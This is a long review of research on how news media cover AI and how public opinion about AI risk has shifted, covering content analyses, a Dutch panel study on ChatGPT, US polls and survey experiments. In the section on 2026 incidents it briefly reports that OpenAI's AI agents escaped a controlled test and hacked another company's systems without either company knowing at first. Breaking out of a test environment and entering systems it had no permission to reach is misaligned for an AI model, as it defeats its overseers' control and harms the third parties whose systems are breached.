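Sanguinetti reviewed 55 studies published between 2020 and early 2025 and concluded that news coverage of AI is mostly positive, speculative and focused on business. But *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three major US dailies tended to be cautious and to write more about current uses of AI than about distant possibilities. Other researchers, including Ryazanov and colleagues, found that coverage had become more negative.

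| Study | Coverage and period | What researchers labelled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues | Mainstream online media worldwide, 2022 to July 2025 | Articles on generative AI | Mostly positive, less than 30% negative |
| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | AI news, August 2024 to July 2025 | Headlines | 18.3% positive, 5.1% negative |
| Piper and Pearman | Four North American newspapers, 2022 to September 2024 | Articles | 33.1% negative |
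| *An Alien in the Newsroom* | Ten European and American newspapers, June 2022 to May 2023 | Headlines | Negative sentiment up 59% after ChatGPT |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | 18 popular free websites, June 2022 to May 2023 | Sentences mentioning AI | More references to danger after ChatGPT |

Some of these results do not conflict, because coverage can be mostly positive while becoming more negative, and Sanguinetti's review finds both. Only 25 of its 55 studies mention ChatGPT, so its overall finding depends heavily on earlier coverage, which was more favourable. Ryazanov and colleagues also note that most research before theirs found a positive tone.

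The choice of outlets explains another part of the difference. A worldwide sample includes many articles from countries where AI coverage is more hopeful than in North America. Sanguinetti and Palomo's anxiety index also moved in opposite directions in regional and national papers. But geography can't explain the whole difference, because 31 of the studies in Sanguinetti's review include American or British media.

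Researchers who study tone also measure different things. Headlines are short and often neutral, which helps explain why *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* found far less negativity in headlines than Piper and Pearman found in whole articles. Reitis-Munstermann and colleagues classified the sentiment of the article, not its attitude to AI. Their negative stories include bankrupt start-ups and investment shortages, and their positive ones include funding rounds and awards. A report that a company has raised $50 million to automate call centres would probably count as positive, but a call-centre worker might find it alarming.

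Tone also depends on who is quoted. *Disappointment or hype?* found a more positive tone when only developers or vendors discussed their own AI products. This fits the complaint in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, which cites Canadian research that found very few critical voices in established media. Most of the research it cites predates the boom in generative AI.

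João Magalhães and Rik Smit disagree that journalists have systematically hyped AI. They studied coverage in the *New York Times*, *De Volkskrant* in the Netherlands and *Folha de S.Paulo* in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023, and found that it frequently compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change. But in the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, Magalhães argues that the newspapers served the interests of technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable. A positive-to-negative scale would not show that coverage that is gloomy about AI can also be uncritical of the companies that make it.

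Differences in dates, outlets and methods can explain much of the disagreement, but nobody can say how much each contributes until researchers apply several methods to the same articles.

### Coverage in late 2025 and 2026

Academic measurements lag well behind the news. Piper and Pearman's study dates from 2026, but the newest articles it analyzes are from September 2024. The Joint Research Centre's count and *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* both cover news only up to July 2025.

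The measurements for 2026 come from CARMA, a media-analysis company. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covers 6,006 articles published between January and June in 500 leading outlets across 45 markets. A March 2026 CARMA report found that coverage worldwide was optimistic and audiences were more cautious, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. In CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, 57% of AI coverage was positive, compared with 69% of stories about investment.

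CARMA's figures suggest that business news still makes AI coverage look favourable. They do not show how coverage has changed in the United States, where the share of people telling Gallup they see more harm than good in AI rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Testing whether more negative coverage came before that rise would require the same measure of American coverage in both years.

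## Studies that follow news coverage and opinion over time

Polls and counts of news stories can show whether worry and coverage rose together, but not whether the people who saw the coverage were the ones who became worried. To find that out, researchers need a *panel study*, which interviews the same people repeatedly, and a record of what those people's news sources published between interviews. Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025), in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, combined the two in the Netherlands during ChatGPT's first year. They note that researchers have rarely studied both how news outlets judge a new technology and how their audiences judge it.

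### A Dutch panel study of ChatGPT

Dubèl and colleagues wanted to test the theory that news outlets help create *moral panics*, bursts of intense, negative debate in which concern outgrows the actual threat. If that happened with ChatGPT, coverage should have become more frequent and more negative during 2023, and the people who saw the most negative coverage should have become the most negative themselves.

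The researchers collected 2,056 articles that mentioned ChatGPT between January and October 2023 from eight Dutch newspapers, their websites and three online news sites. Software translated each sentence containing the word "ChatGPT" into English and labelled it negative, neutral or positive towards ChatGPT. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones, so it could range from −1 to +1. The software's labels agreed fairly well with a human coder's on 100 of the sentences.

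The survey included four rounds of questions about ChatGPT, the first in January and February 2023 and the last in September and October. After quality checks, the sample had 1,212 people in the first of these rounds and 750 in the last. In each round, people who said they had heard of ChatGPT rated on seven-point scales how much it would affect society and whether it would make society worse or better. In a round before these four, people had reported how many days a week they used each news outlet.

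To link the two halves, Dubèl and colleagues estimated how much ChatGPT coverage each person could have seen in the four weeks before each round. Let *U* be the number of days a week a person uses an outlet, *A* the number of ChatGPT articles it published and *S* their average tone. The two exposure scores, each added up over all outlets, are:

- Amount = ln(Σ *U* × *A*)
- Tone = Σ *U* × *A* × *S*

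Suppose newspaper A published 40 articles about ChatGPT with an average tone of −0.2, and newspaper B published 10 with an average tone of +0.1. Joost reads A six days a week and B one day a week. Marieke reads A one day a week and B five days a week.

| | Joost | Marieke |
|---|---|---|
| Use × articles | (6 × 40) + (1 × 10) = 250 | (1 × 40) + (5 × 10) = 90 |
| Amount score (natural logarithm) | 5.5 | 4.5 |
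| Tone score | (240 × −0.2) + (10 × 0.1) = −47 | (40 × −0.2) + (50 × 0.1) = −3 |

Joost could have seen almost three times as much coverage as Marieke, and far more of it was negative. The logarithm stops a few very heavy readers from dominating the results. But both scores measure what people could have read, and Joost may read only the football pages. In the tone score, equal amounts of praise and criticism also cancel out, giving the same zero as no coverage. Dubèl and colleagues therefore used separate scores for negative, neutral and positive coverage in their main test of tone.

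### What exposure to news predicted

The share of the sample that had heard of ChatGPT rose from 56% in the first round to 88% in the last. People with more exposure to ChatGPT coverage tended to hear of it sooner. Among people who had not yet heard of it and were average in other respects, the statistical model predicts that 45% of those with low exposure (one standard deviation below the mean) would hear of it by the next interview, compared with 54% of those with high exposure (one standard deviation above). The predicted gap between Joost and Marieke is only about 2.5 percentage points.

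Education mattered more than news exposure for learning about ChatGPT. In the model, people in the top education group had about 2.5 times the odds of those in the middle group, while an extra standard deviation of news exposure multiplied the odds by about 1.2.

Exposure to negative coverage did not predict whether people came to think ChatGPT would make society worse. The estimated effect of one additional standard deviation of negative coverage was −0.01 standard deviations, and the margin of error makes an effect much larger than 0.1 unlikely. Positive coverage had no detectable effect either. People who were optimistic about technology gave more positive ratings, even after the researchers accounted for their previous answers.

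These results fit agenda setting better than framing, since people seem to have learned from the news that ChatGPT existed without adopting the opinions expressed there. But people can hear of a technology without ranking it among the country's important issues, so the study did not test salience.

Dubèl and colleagues also report that views of ChatGPT grew slightly more positive over time. On the scale from 1 (worse for society) to 7 (better), the mean was 3.58 in the first round, 3.32 in March and April, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. Views were a little negative throughout and ended almost where they began. The reported improvement is a recovery from the spring low, because the model compares each answer with the person's previous one and its results therefore start with the second round.

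The spring dip came while coverage was increasing, but a change in who answered the question could also explain it. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered, and many of them had only recently heard of it. If these newcomers were more sceptical than the early enthusiasts, the average would have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

### How far the Dutch result extends

The finding that tone had no effect comes from a study of one product in one country over ten months. A person can find ChatGPT useful and still fear what more powerful systems will do. An article about human extinction would affect the tone score only through its sentences about ChatGPT. The researchers asked how often people watched television news and used YouTube, Twitter and TikTok, but did not measure what they saw there. They also asked about newspaper and website use only once, although habits change.

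The survey itself may have affected awareness, since anyone asked about ChatGPT in February had heard of it by April. The sample came from an online panel that was not randomly drawn. Dubèl and colleagues removed people who said in one round that they knew of ChatGPT and in a later round that they had never heard of it, because they suspected that some had learned to answer no to skip questions.

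A more serious problem is that the tone of Dutch coverage hardly changed. Negative sentences became somewhat less common and neutral ones more common, but overall tone showed no trend. If news shapes opinion, steady coverage should produce steady opinion, which is roughly what happened. The researchers could still compare outlets, but without a surge in alarming stories they could not test the theory properly. They acknowledge that they could not show whether news causes a moral panic, because none occurred during the study.

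They suggest three reasons why no panic occurred. ChatGPT seemed most likely to affect skilled workers, while earlier panics tended to concern children and other vulnerable groups. Journalists and governments may also have become better at handling new technology. Finally, the panic may not have happened yet because few children were using chatbots in 2023.

Studies that link news coverage to surveys can reveal effects on opinion. Dubèl and colleagues cite Boukes, Damstra and Vliegenthart (2019), who found that news coverage affected two of four attributes of consumer confidence. But people can check economic news against their own wages and shopping bills, while few could check claims about ChatGPT's effect on society in 2023.

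### Polls and coverage on the same calendar

Nobody has published an equivalent American panel alongside the Pew Research Center's polls, so the American comparison rests on timing. The jump in concern that Pew measured coincided with the surge in coverage of generative AI. Coverage kept growing until January 2024, but concern was one point lower in Pew's next poll, in August 2024. Coverage had nearly halved by March 2025, while concern had fallen by just one more point by June.

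Early coverage may have had a lasting effect that later coverage could not repeat. In the Netherlands, the share of people who had never heard of ChatGPT fell from 44% to 12% in eight months, so few people were left to form a first impression. If Americans also formed their first impressions in 2023, later stories would have reached fewer people who had not yet made up their minds. This would explain the plateau, but the plateau could also have occurred if news never mattered and people were reacting to ChatGPT itself.

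Pew's six yearly polls are too few to distinguish between these explanations. The changes from one poll to the next were +1, +14, −1, −1 and +2 points. Any factor that rose between the second and third polls and was otherwise constant would have changes that correlate with Pew's at 0.98. The amount of news coverage roughly followed this pattern, but so did the number of people trying chatbots and the number of scientists warning about them.

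More frequent polls weaken the idea that the amount of coverage drives concern. In YouGov's polls, pessimism about AI's effect on society rose between December 2024 and March 2025. The share expecting a positive effect fell from 35% to 30%, and the share expecting a negative effect on their own lives rose from 22% to 28%. This happened near the end of the long decline in coverage of generative AI, although a separate count of AI headlines increased in January 2025. Coverage may have become more negative as it declined, but no measurement of American news covers those months in enough detail to check.

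Polls also differ on the direction of opinion. The share telling Gallup (2026) that AI does more harm than good was lower in 2025 than in 2023 or 2026, yet YouGov recorded its sharp rise in pessimism in the first half of 2025. Researchers could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether opinion follows news coverage, depending on which of the two polls they used.

### Opinion before and after the 2026 incidents

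The summer and autumn of 2026 came closer to a test. OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, and that neither company had known at first. In September, a researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence, and the Anthropic scientist Evan Hubinger put the chance of that within a decade at more than 10%. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) describes these events and reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September. In the poll, 69% of Americans said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

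Prominent insiders were issuing warnings and most of the public had noticed the story, so public alarm should have risen whether people follow experts or the news. Poll results are mixed on whether it did.

| Poll and question | Earlier result | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac: AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% |
| Reuters/Ipsos: AI is having a negative impact on society | 36% (August 2026) | 39% |
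| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% |
| YouGov: concerned about AI ending humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% |

The Quinnipiac University Poll described its September result as "little changed" from March, and a two-point fall is well within sampling error. Its 11-point rise came earlier, between April 2025 and March 2026. The three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll could also be due to chance. That poll had a margin of error of three points, and if August's was similar, the margin for the difference between them is about four. The "new high" in the headline is the highest result since the pollster first asked the question in March 2026.

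YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in an Economist/YouGov poll of 18–21 September. If the three groups were equal in size, the national figure would be about 42%. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also reports rising worry after a week of public warnings.

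Quinnipiac and YouGov could both be right, because they asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good in their day-to-day lives. An agent that breaks into a company's computers has little effect on most people's daily lives, and someone who already expected more harm than good could not report becoming more worried. YouGov asked how serious the risks were, so a person could move from "somewhat" to "very" serious and still expect AI to help with homework and tax forms.

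In Quinnipiac's March survey, 80% of Americans were already somewhat or very concerned about AI, but only 38% were very concerned. New warnings could therefore make many of these people more worried without adding much to the number who were worried at all.

How pollsters find respondents may also contribute. YouGov's opt-in panel could exaggerate the rise in concern if its members reacted more strongly to the September news than other Americans did, for example because they follow the news more closely.

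National averages can also hide a change within one group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose by 19 points among liberals after 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, that rise adds about five points to the national figure. The increase covers three years, so the summer's incidents can't account for all of it and may not account for any of it.

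A simple theory of news influence doesn't easily explain this split. In the 27-country study of AI coverage from 2022 to 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in a larger share of their stories about AI's harms than left-leaning outlets did. If those mentions directly raised concern, conservatives should have become at least as worried as liberals. Perhaps conservatives read the stories but distrusted the scientists quoted in them, or perhaps political loyalties came to affect their views more than coverage did.

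Several other autumn polls can't show whether opinion changed. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but gave no earlier figure. Quinnipiac's 73% for concern about human survival also has no earlier figure for comparison. In May, before the autumn's warnings, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported 64% in the autumn, but the two polls came from different organisations, so the drop doesn't show that the warnings reassured people. YouGov's three answers also add up to 100%, so anyone unsure either had to choose one of them or was left out of the total.

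The polls suggest that the incidents made some people see AI's risks as more serious but did not change the overall balance of opinion about AI's effects. The evidence that the overall balance did not change is stronger, because Quinnipiac repeated its question and published both results.

### A change of opinion without more news

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys were finished by 19 July, so they describe opinion before the September warnings. Between the surveys, general expectations about AI stayed flat, while opposition to new local data centres rose by 12 points. The share of respondents who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI was 78% in early 2026 and 76% in the summer.

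Opposition to data centres grew even though people did not report hearing more about AI. It rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so it was not simply a reaction to one party's media. Coverage of data centres in particular may have increased, or people may have been responding to nearby construction. A general question about AI news would not measure either of these.

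Many individuals also changed their answers even though the totals stayed flat. The correlation between people's answers about AI's impact on the country in the two surveys was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their relative position. Some of this movement must come from careless answering or uncertainty about which option fits best. The rest could include real effects of news in both directions, for example if one person read about a medical discovery and another about layoffs. Such effects would cancel out in national averages, but researchers could detect them with a panel like the Dutch one if they knew what each person had read.

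### News that reflects opinion

Public opinion can also influence news coverage. The political scientists Christopher Wlezien and Stuart Soroka argued in 2024 that news coverage reflects public opinion and government policy. Editors want stories that interest their audience, and reporters cover what governments do, which may be a response to voters. Public worry about AI and coverage of it could therefore rise together even if the articles changed no one's mind.

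Some AI coverage follows opinion because it reports on polls. In September 2026, Reuters published a story about growing wariness of AI because Americans had told a pollster that they were wary. Software that measures tone would probably label that story negative, and a researcher could then find that negative coverage coincided with negative opinion. Residents who organise against data centres can also give local reporters something to cover. Policy affects coverage too. One of the peaks in coverage of generative AI in 2023 came as the European Parliament was settling its position on new AI rules.

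To separate the effect of news on public concern from the effect of concern on news, researchers need to know which changed first. News leads concern if the amount or tone of last month's news helps to predict this month's concern, even when last month's concern is already known. Concern leads news if last month's concern helps to predict the amount or tone of this month's news, even when last month's news is already known. Both can happen at once, with each strengthening the other.

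Annual polls are too infrequent to show whether news coverage or public opinion changes first. An editor can respond to a poll within a day, and an alarming story may affect readers for only a few weeks. Even frequent polls may not show whether one influences the other, because an event such as the hacking by OpenAI's agents can change both at once.

The Dutch design avoids part of this problem. One reader's opinion of ChatGPT has almost no effect on what a national newspaper prints, so differences between readers are unlikely to reflect their influence on the news. But readers do choose their newspapers, and someone who distrusts technology may prefer a paper that covers it skeptically. Dubèl and colleagues reduced this bias by measuring outlet use before the ChatGPT questions began and accounting for each person's previous opinion. They also suggest recording which articles people open,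 so that researchers would know what Joost read instead of assuming he read his whole newspaper.

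## Experiments on reading about AI risk

Experiments avoid the problem of readers choosing their own newspapers, because researchers decide at random who reads what. Large groups will be much alike in age, politics and earlier opinions, so a clear difference in their answers afterwards must come from what they read.

### Headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 participants from Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and the third had 4,800 Americans in June. The researchers preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses before collecting the answers.

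Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, and a fourth group read nothing. One group read about AI as a catastrophic risk, one about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, and one about benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the prose would be similar across groups.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, present harms and benefits. For the *capability* question, they judged how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each one. That wording could mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment participants instead rated each outcome's *likelihood* within ten years and its *impact* if it occurred. The third experiment included all three questions.

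The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average ratings. The P-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and three or four of those would have P-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance, so the table gives P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P |
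|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause catastrophe | First, 1–5 | +0.28 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause catastrophe | Third, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause present harms | First, 1–5 | +0.18 | Under 0.01 |
| Capability to cause present harms | Third, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause present harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
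| Likelihood of present harms | Second, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms | Third, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Catastrophe headlines raised the rating of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for present harms also rose, though only one rise was statistically significant. The seventh, for the perceived impact of present harms, fell by 0.42, which just missed significance. That fall did not recur in the larger third experiment, where the P-value implies a margin of error from about −0.2 to +0.4.

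Participants in the third experiment rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe, and AI as more capable of causing them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than biased software. None of the three questions was about worry, so the experiments are better evidence of what people think AI can do than of how concerned they are. Gilardi nonetheless said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that people are "much more worried about present risks".

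### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Hoes and Gilardi's results count against the claim that reading about extinction makes a person take bias and job losses less seriously. The claim is one version of an argument by some critics of extinction warnings, who say the warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does, to the benefit of technology companies. People don't seem to have a fixed amount of worry about AI, either. In a survey by the website Clearer Thinking, people who worried more about any one of 16 harms tended to worry more about each of the others, with an average correlation of 0.48.

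The experiments are less informative about what people think of unprompted. Hoes and Gilardi asked everyone directly about present harms, such as biased decisions, and the questions themselves remind people of those harms. If a distraction works by making people forget present harms, asking about them would remove its effect.

Another version of the claim is that institutions are distracted. A regulator that assigns ten staff to loss-of-control scenarios has ten fewer for discrimination complaints, whereas a survey respondent can raise one rating without lowering another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's finding is evidence against individuals being distracted, but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions.

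*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the institutional argument into steps. Extinction warnings would first have to cause something, such as more hype and investment in AI, which would then have to draw effort away from present harms. According to the paper, the first step is doubtful because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and could also have prompted the warnings. The paper acknowledges that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from present harms. Survey experiments on the public can't settle this dispute because it is about what executives and officials do.

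### Stories, articles and descriptions

Readers' concern about AI depends on the form of a message as well as its subject. In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about a harm from AI, such as a deepfake, a harmful chatbot, biased facial recognition or the design of a chemical weapon. Each story had two versions, one about a single identifiable victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but it rose significantly more after the single-victim versions. Participants also found these versions more vivid, which statistically accounted for the greater rise in concern.

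This is a problem for people who want to warn about extinction, which has no victims yet. But the most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. That was the only invented future case; the other stories were based on news reports. A writer can apparently make a future harm vivid by describing one victim.

Clearer Thinking's study, described in Travis M.'s *Study Report*, found that adding detail had less effect. In October 2025 the researchers asked 403 Americans about their general concern over AI, took them through 16 possible harms one at a time, and then asked about general concern again. The group's two write-ups don't report how general concern changed. They focus on a randomised comparison within the study, in which 200 people saw a one-sentence definition of each harm and 203 also saw a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14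 points higher with the longer descriptions, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Groups of about 200 could easily miss a real effect of that size, so Travis M. goes too far in concluding that the extra information made no difference. Both groups had also just read what the harm was, so the comparison tests only the effect of more detail. Someone who had never thought about voice-cloning scams would have learned of them from the short version. The descriptions explained each problem in general terms and seldom focused on one person, which may be why they had less effect than the victim stories.

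Full articles have produced larger effects than short messages. In May 2024, researchers gave more than 3,000 US adults a definition of AI, then showed some of them a mock news article of about 400 words. A critical article lowered ratings of AI's future effects on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, and a favourable one raised them by 0.40. In an earlier experiment that used only a sentence and a picture, support for AI development was 58% among people who saw no message, 59% after a favourable message and 55% after an unfavourable one.

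Frightening and hopeful articles can also have different effects. In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment for an Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read a frightening article about AI catastrophe, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. The frightening article raised risk ratings most, with 9% of its readers choosing "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. But readers found it less credible than the hopeful article, and this reduced its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal AI regulator, with no significant difference between them. The experiment used only one article for each emotion, so other features of the writing could explain the results, and Johanna asks readers to treat them with caution.

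Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk had the least potential to mobilise people in every demographic group, while jobs and children had the most. They argue that people dismiss reminders of death to protect themselves. Outright dismissal is hard to reconcile with the higher risk ratings that Johanna and Hoes and Gilardi recorded after similar messages. People may accept that the danger is greater and still prefer to campaign on other issues, such as how AI affects their children.

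### Telling people what experts think

If people follow experts once informed, telling them what experts estimate should move their own estimates towards those of experts. Three sets of experiments come close to testing this.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. In March 2024 they divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts predicted AI capable of replacing workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave the fourth no date. The dates made no meaningful difference to when people expected jobs to disappear, or to their support for retraining or a universal basic income. Only the 2060 forecast, the least urgent, significantly raised worry about losing work. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found it more believable than the others.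 If people simply deferred to experts, those given the 2026 forecast would have expected job losses sooner than those given the 2060 one.

In an informal poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, about 500 Americans estimated the probability that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, and then estimated it again. Overall, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it. The argument from expert opinion, which cited expert estimates of extinction, was the least effective at raising participants' estimates.

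This result may reflect people following experts rather than ignoring them. The argument gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate, and the median participant had started at 11%. As a reader of the results pointed out, someone who moved towards the experts' number would often have had to lower their own estimate. Only about 45 people can have read each of the eleven arguments, so the ranking could also be due to chance. People found one of the arguments, a decoy about AI and music production, about as compelling as the real ones.

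In the same project, counterarguments affected how people responded. In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When the researchers removed the counterarguments in a later round, estimates rose on balance.

*How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on messages saying that scientists agree about beneficial uses of AI. The messages made people think that scientists agreed more, which in turn made them more hopeful, more favourable to AI and more willing to support AI research. This shows that messages about expert agreement can influence opinion, but not that they can cause alarm. The result also applies poorly to catastrophe, because experts disagree widely about it and an honest message could not claim a consensus.

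A direct test would give a random half of participants the experts' median estimate and the spread around it, then ask everyone for a probability. If people follow experts, those given the experts' figures should lower their estimates if they started above the median and raise them if they started below it. These changes could cancel out, leaving the average the same even if everyone who saw the figures had moved toward the median.

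### How long the effects last

Hoes and Gilardi, like Menon and Zhang, questioned each participant only once, so their experiments can't show whether any change in opinion lasted a week. Experiments on other political subjects suggest that some of the effect lasts. In 2017, researchers gave Americans articles for or against legalising marijuana, in the style of Fox News or MSNBC, and questioned them again a week later. The Fox-style article initially moved opinion by about 0.13 standard deviations, which was borderline statistically significant, and the estimate was almost unchanged after a week. Two experiments in 2021, on breaking up large technology companies, also found signs that effects could last a week, though some of these signs were clearer than others.

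Opinions about AI could be less durable, because people hear so much else about it. Studies of climate change and crime have found that the effects of information fade quickly, especially when people later hear conflicting messages. It is harder to test whether repeated stories have a cumulative effect. The researchers who ran the marijuana experiment concluded that a study large enough to measure one would be practically impossible.

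### Why experiments and panels can differ

Headlines changed people's answers in these experiments, but in the Dutch panel, exposure to negative coverage of ChatGPT did not change people's judgments of it. Both results can be correct, and one reason is that the Dutch researchers asked about ChatGPT, not about catastrophe.

Participants in an experiment also have to pay attention, whereas newspaper readers don't. In the study with mock articles, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article's page. The control group ended up with 1,330 people and the two reading groups with 829 and 877. If the groups started out the same size, the reading groups lost more than a third of their participants.

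The experiments also measure concern within minutes of reading, when the story is fresh and the purpose of the question may be obvious. *AI X-risk in the News* found that concern rose by more than 2.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10 after people read an item from *The Economist*. The study asked the same question just before and just after the article, which encourages people to show that it affected them. Hoes and Gilardi compared separate groups and found a rise of about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 10, though they used different texts and a different question.

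Outside an experiment, people meet competing stories and choose what to read. Suppose an alarming article would shift the answer of Joost, the newspaper reader from the Dutch example, by 0.25 standard deviations if he read it carefully and answered at once. If he has a one-in-five chance of reading it, the average effect on readers like him is 0.05. If half of that fades before his next interview, 0.025 remains, and a cheerful article about AI in hospitals may cancel some of it. The Dutch study could not reliably detect effects much smaller than 0.1. Experiments also randomly assign alarming articles to people who would never have opened them, and these people may react differently from the usual readers.

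Experiments can also understate the influence of news. By 2024, control groups had lived through more than a year of heavy AI coverage, so Hoes and Gilardi measured the effect of five more headlines rather than the effect of news compared with none. Early information may have the most influence. At the Harvard event that Kestin and Soares surveyed, the average estimate of existential risk rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, and by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. The survey had no control group, but the results are consistent with the first stories about ChatGPT having had more influence than later ones.

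News can therefore change what people say about AI risk, but these experiments can't show how much of the 14-point rise in Pew's measure of concern it caused. That would require knowing which stories Americans noticed in 2023, what they already believed, and how long each story affected their views.

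## Who is worried and why the public and experts differ

Americans who see the same news and the same expert warnings still disagree about AI. Comparing them can help explain why the public is gloomier than experts. If knowledge calms people, the best-informed members of the public should hold views closest to those of experts. If personal stakes matter most, people who expect to lose from AI should worry most. Trust in AI companies, personal values and party loyalty could also play a part.

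### Familiarity with AI

People who use AI a lot are more optimistic about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed people in June and July 2026 and divided them into non-users (no AI use in the past month), light users (up to "a few times") and heavy users ("many times" or "almost every day").

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
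| Negative for the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Positive for the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Negative for education and skills | 49% | 42% | 31% |
| Negative for jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Negative for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

Heavy users were about half as likely as non-users to expect overall harm, but just as likely to expect harm to jobs and privacy. The two groups differed more in the benefits they expected. In the center's spring survey, 72% of heavy users expected AI to help medical research, compared with 31% of non-users. Familiarity with AI therefore seems to be linked more to expecting benefits than to worrying less about harms.

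Using AI may not produce this hope, since people who already like AI have more reason to use it. Between the two surveys, the share of people who don't use AI rose from 16% to 21%, and the share of that group expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country rose from 46% to 54%. One possible reason is that some people who disliked AI stopped using it.

Concern about AI has not fallen as more Americans have used it. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, although the question changed slightly. The share more concerned than excited about AI barely changed over that period. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, but adults under 30 are the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

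Working in technology doesn't seem to remove the fear of human extinction either. In early 2026, YouGov found that 43% of people who had ever worked in the technology industry were concerned that a technology would end the human race, compared with 41% of all adults. About 6% of the technology workers gave no opinion, compared with about 14% of all adults. But YouGov did not ask about AI specifically, and the technology workers may include people such as former phone salesmen, so this is weak evidence about people who understand AI well.

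Knowledge can also give people more to worry about. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026), 53.3% of respondents had personally come across AI "hallucinations", false statements that an AI presents as fact. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI* reports that college graduates were more concerned about those impacts than people without a high school degree (45% against 25%). Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that graduates and chatbot users were more likely than others to expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries.

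People who know little about AI can be complacent about it as well as afraid. In *Ever Heard of Ethical AI*, Kieslich, Lünich and Došenović (2022) asked nearly 15,000 Germans in 2020 and 2021 which AI issues mattered most to them. Most had not concerned themselves with AI at all, and those who had were generally better educated. The people most likely to suffer from unfair AI systems were especially unaware of the risks. Few people are likely to have stayed so detached since ChatGPT appeared.

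### Personal stakes

In McClain and Park's figures, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI in daily life has risen most steadily among young Americans, who have the most working years ahead of them.

| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 61% | 59% |

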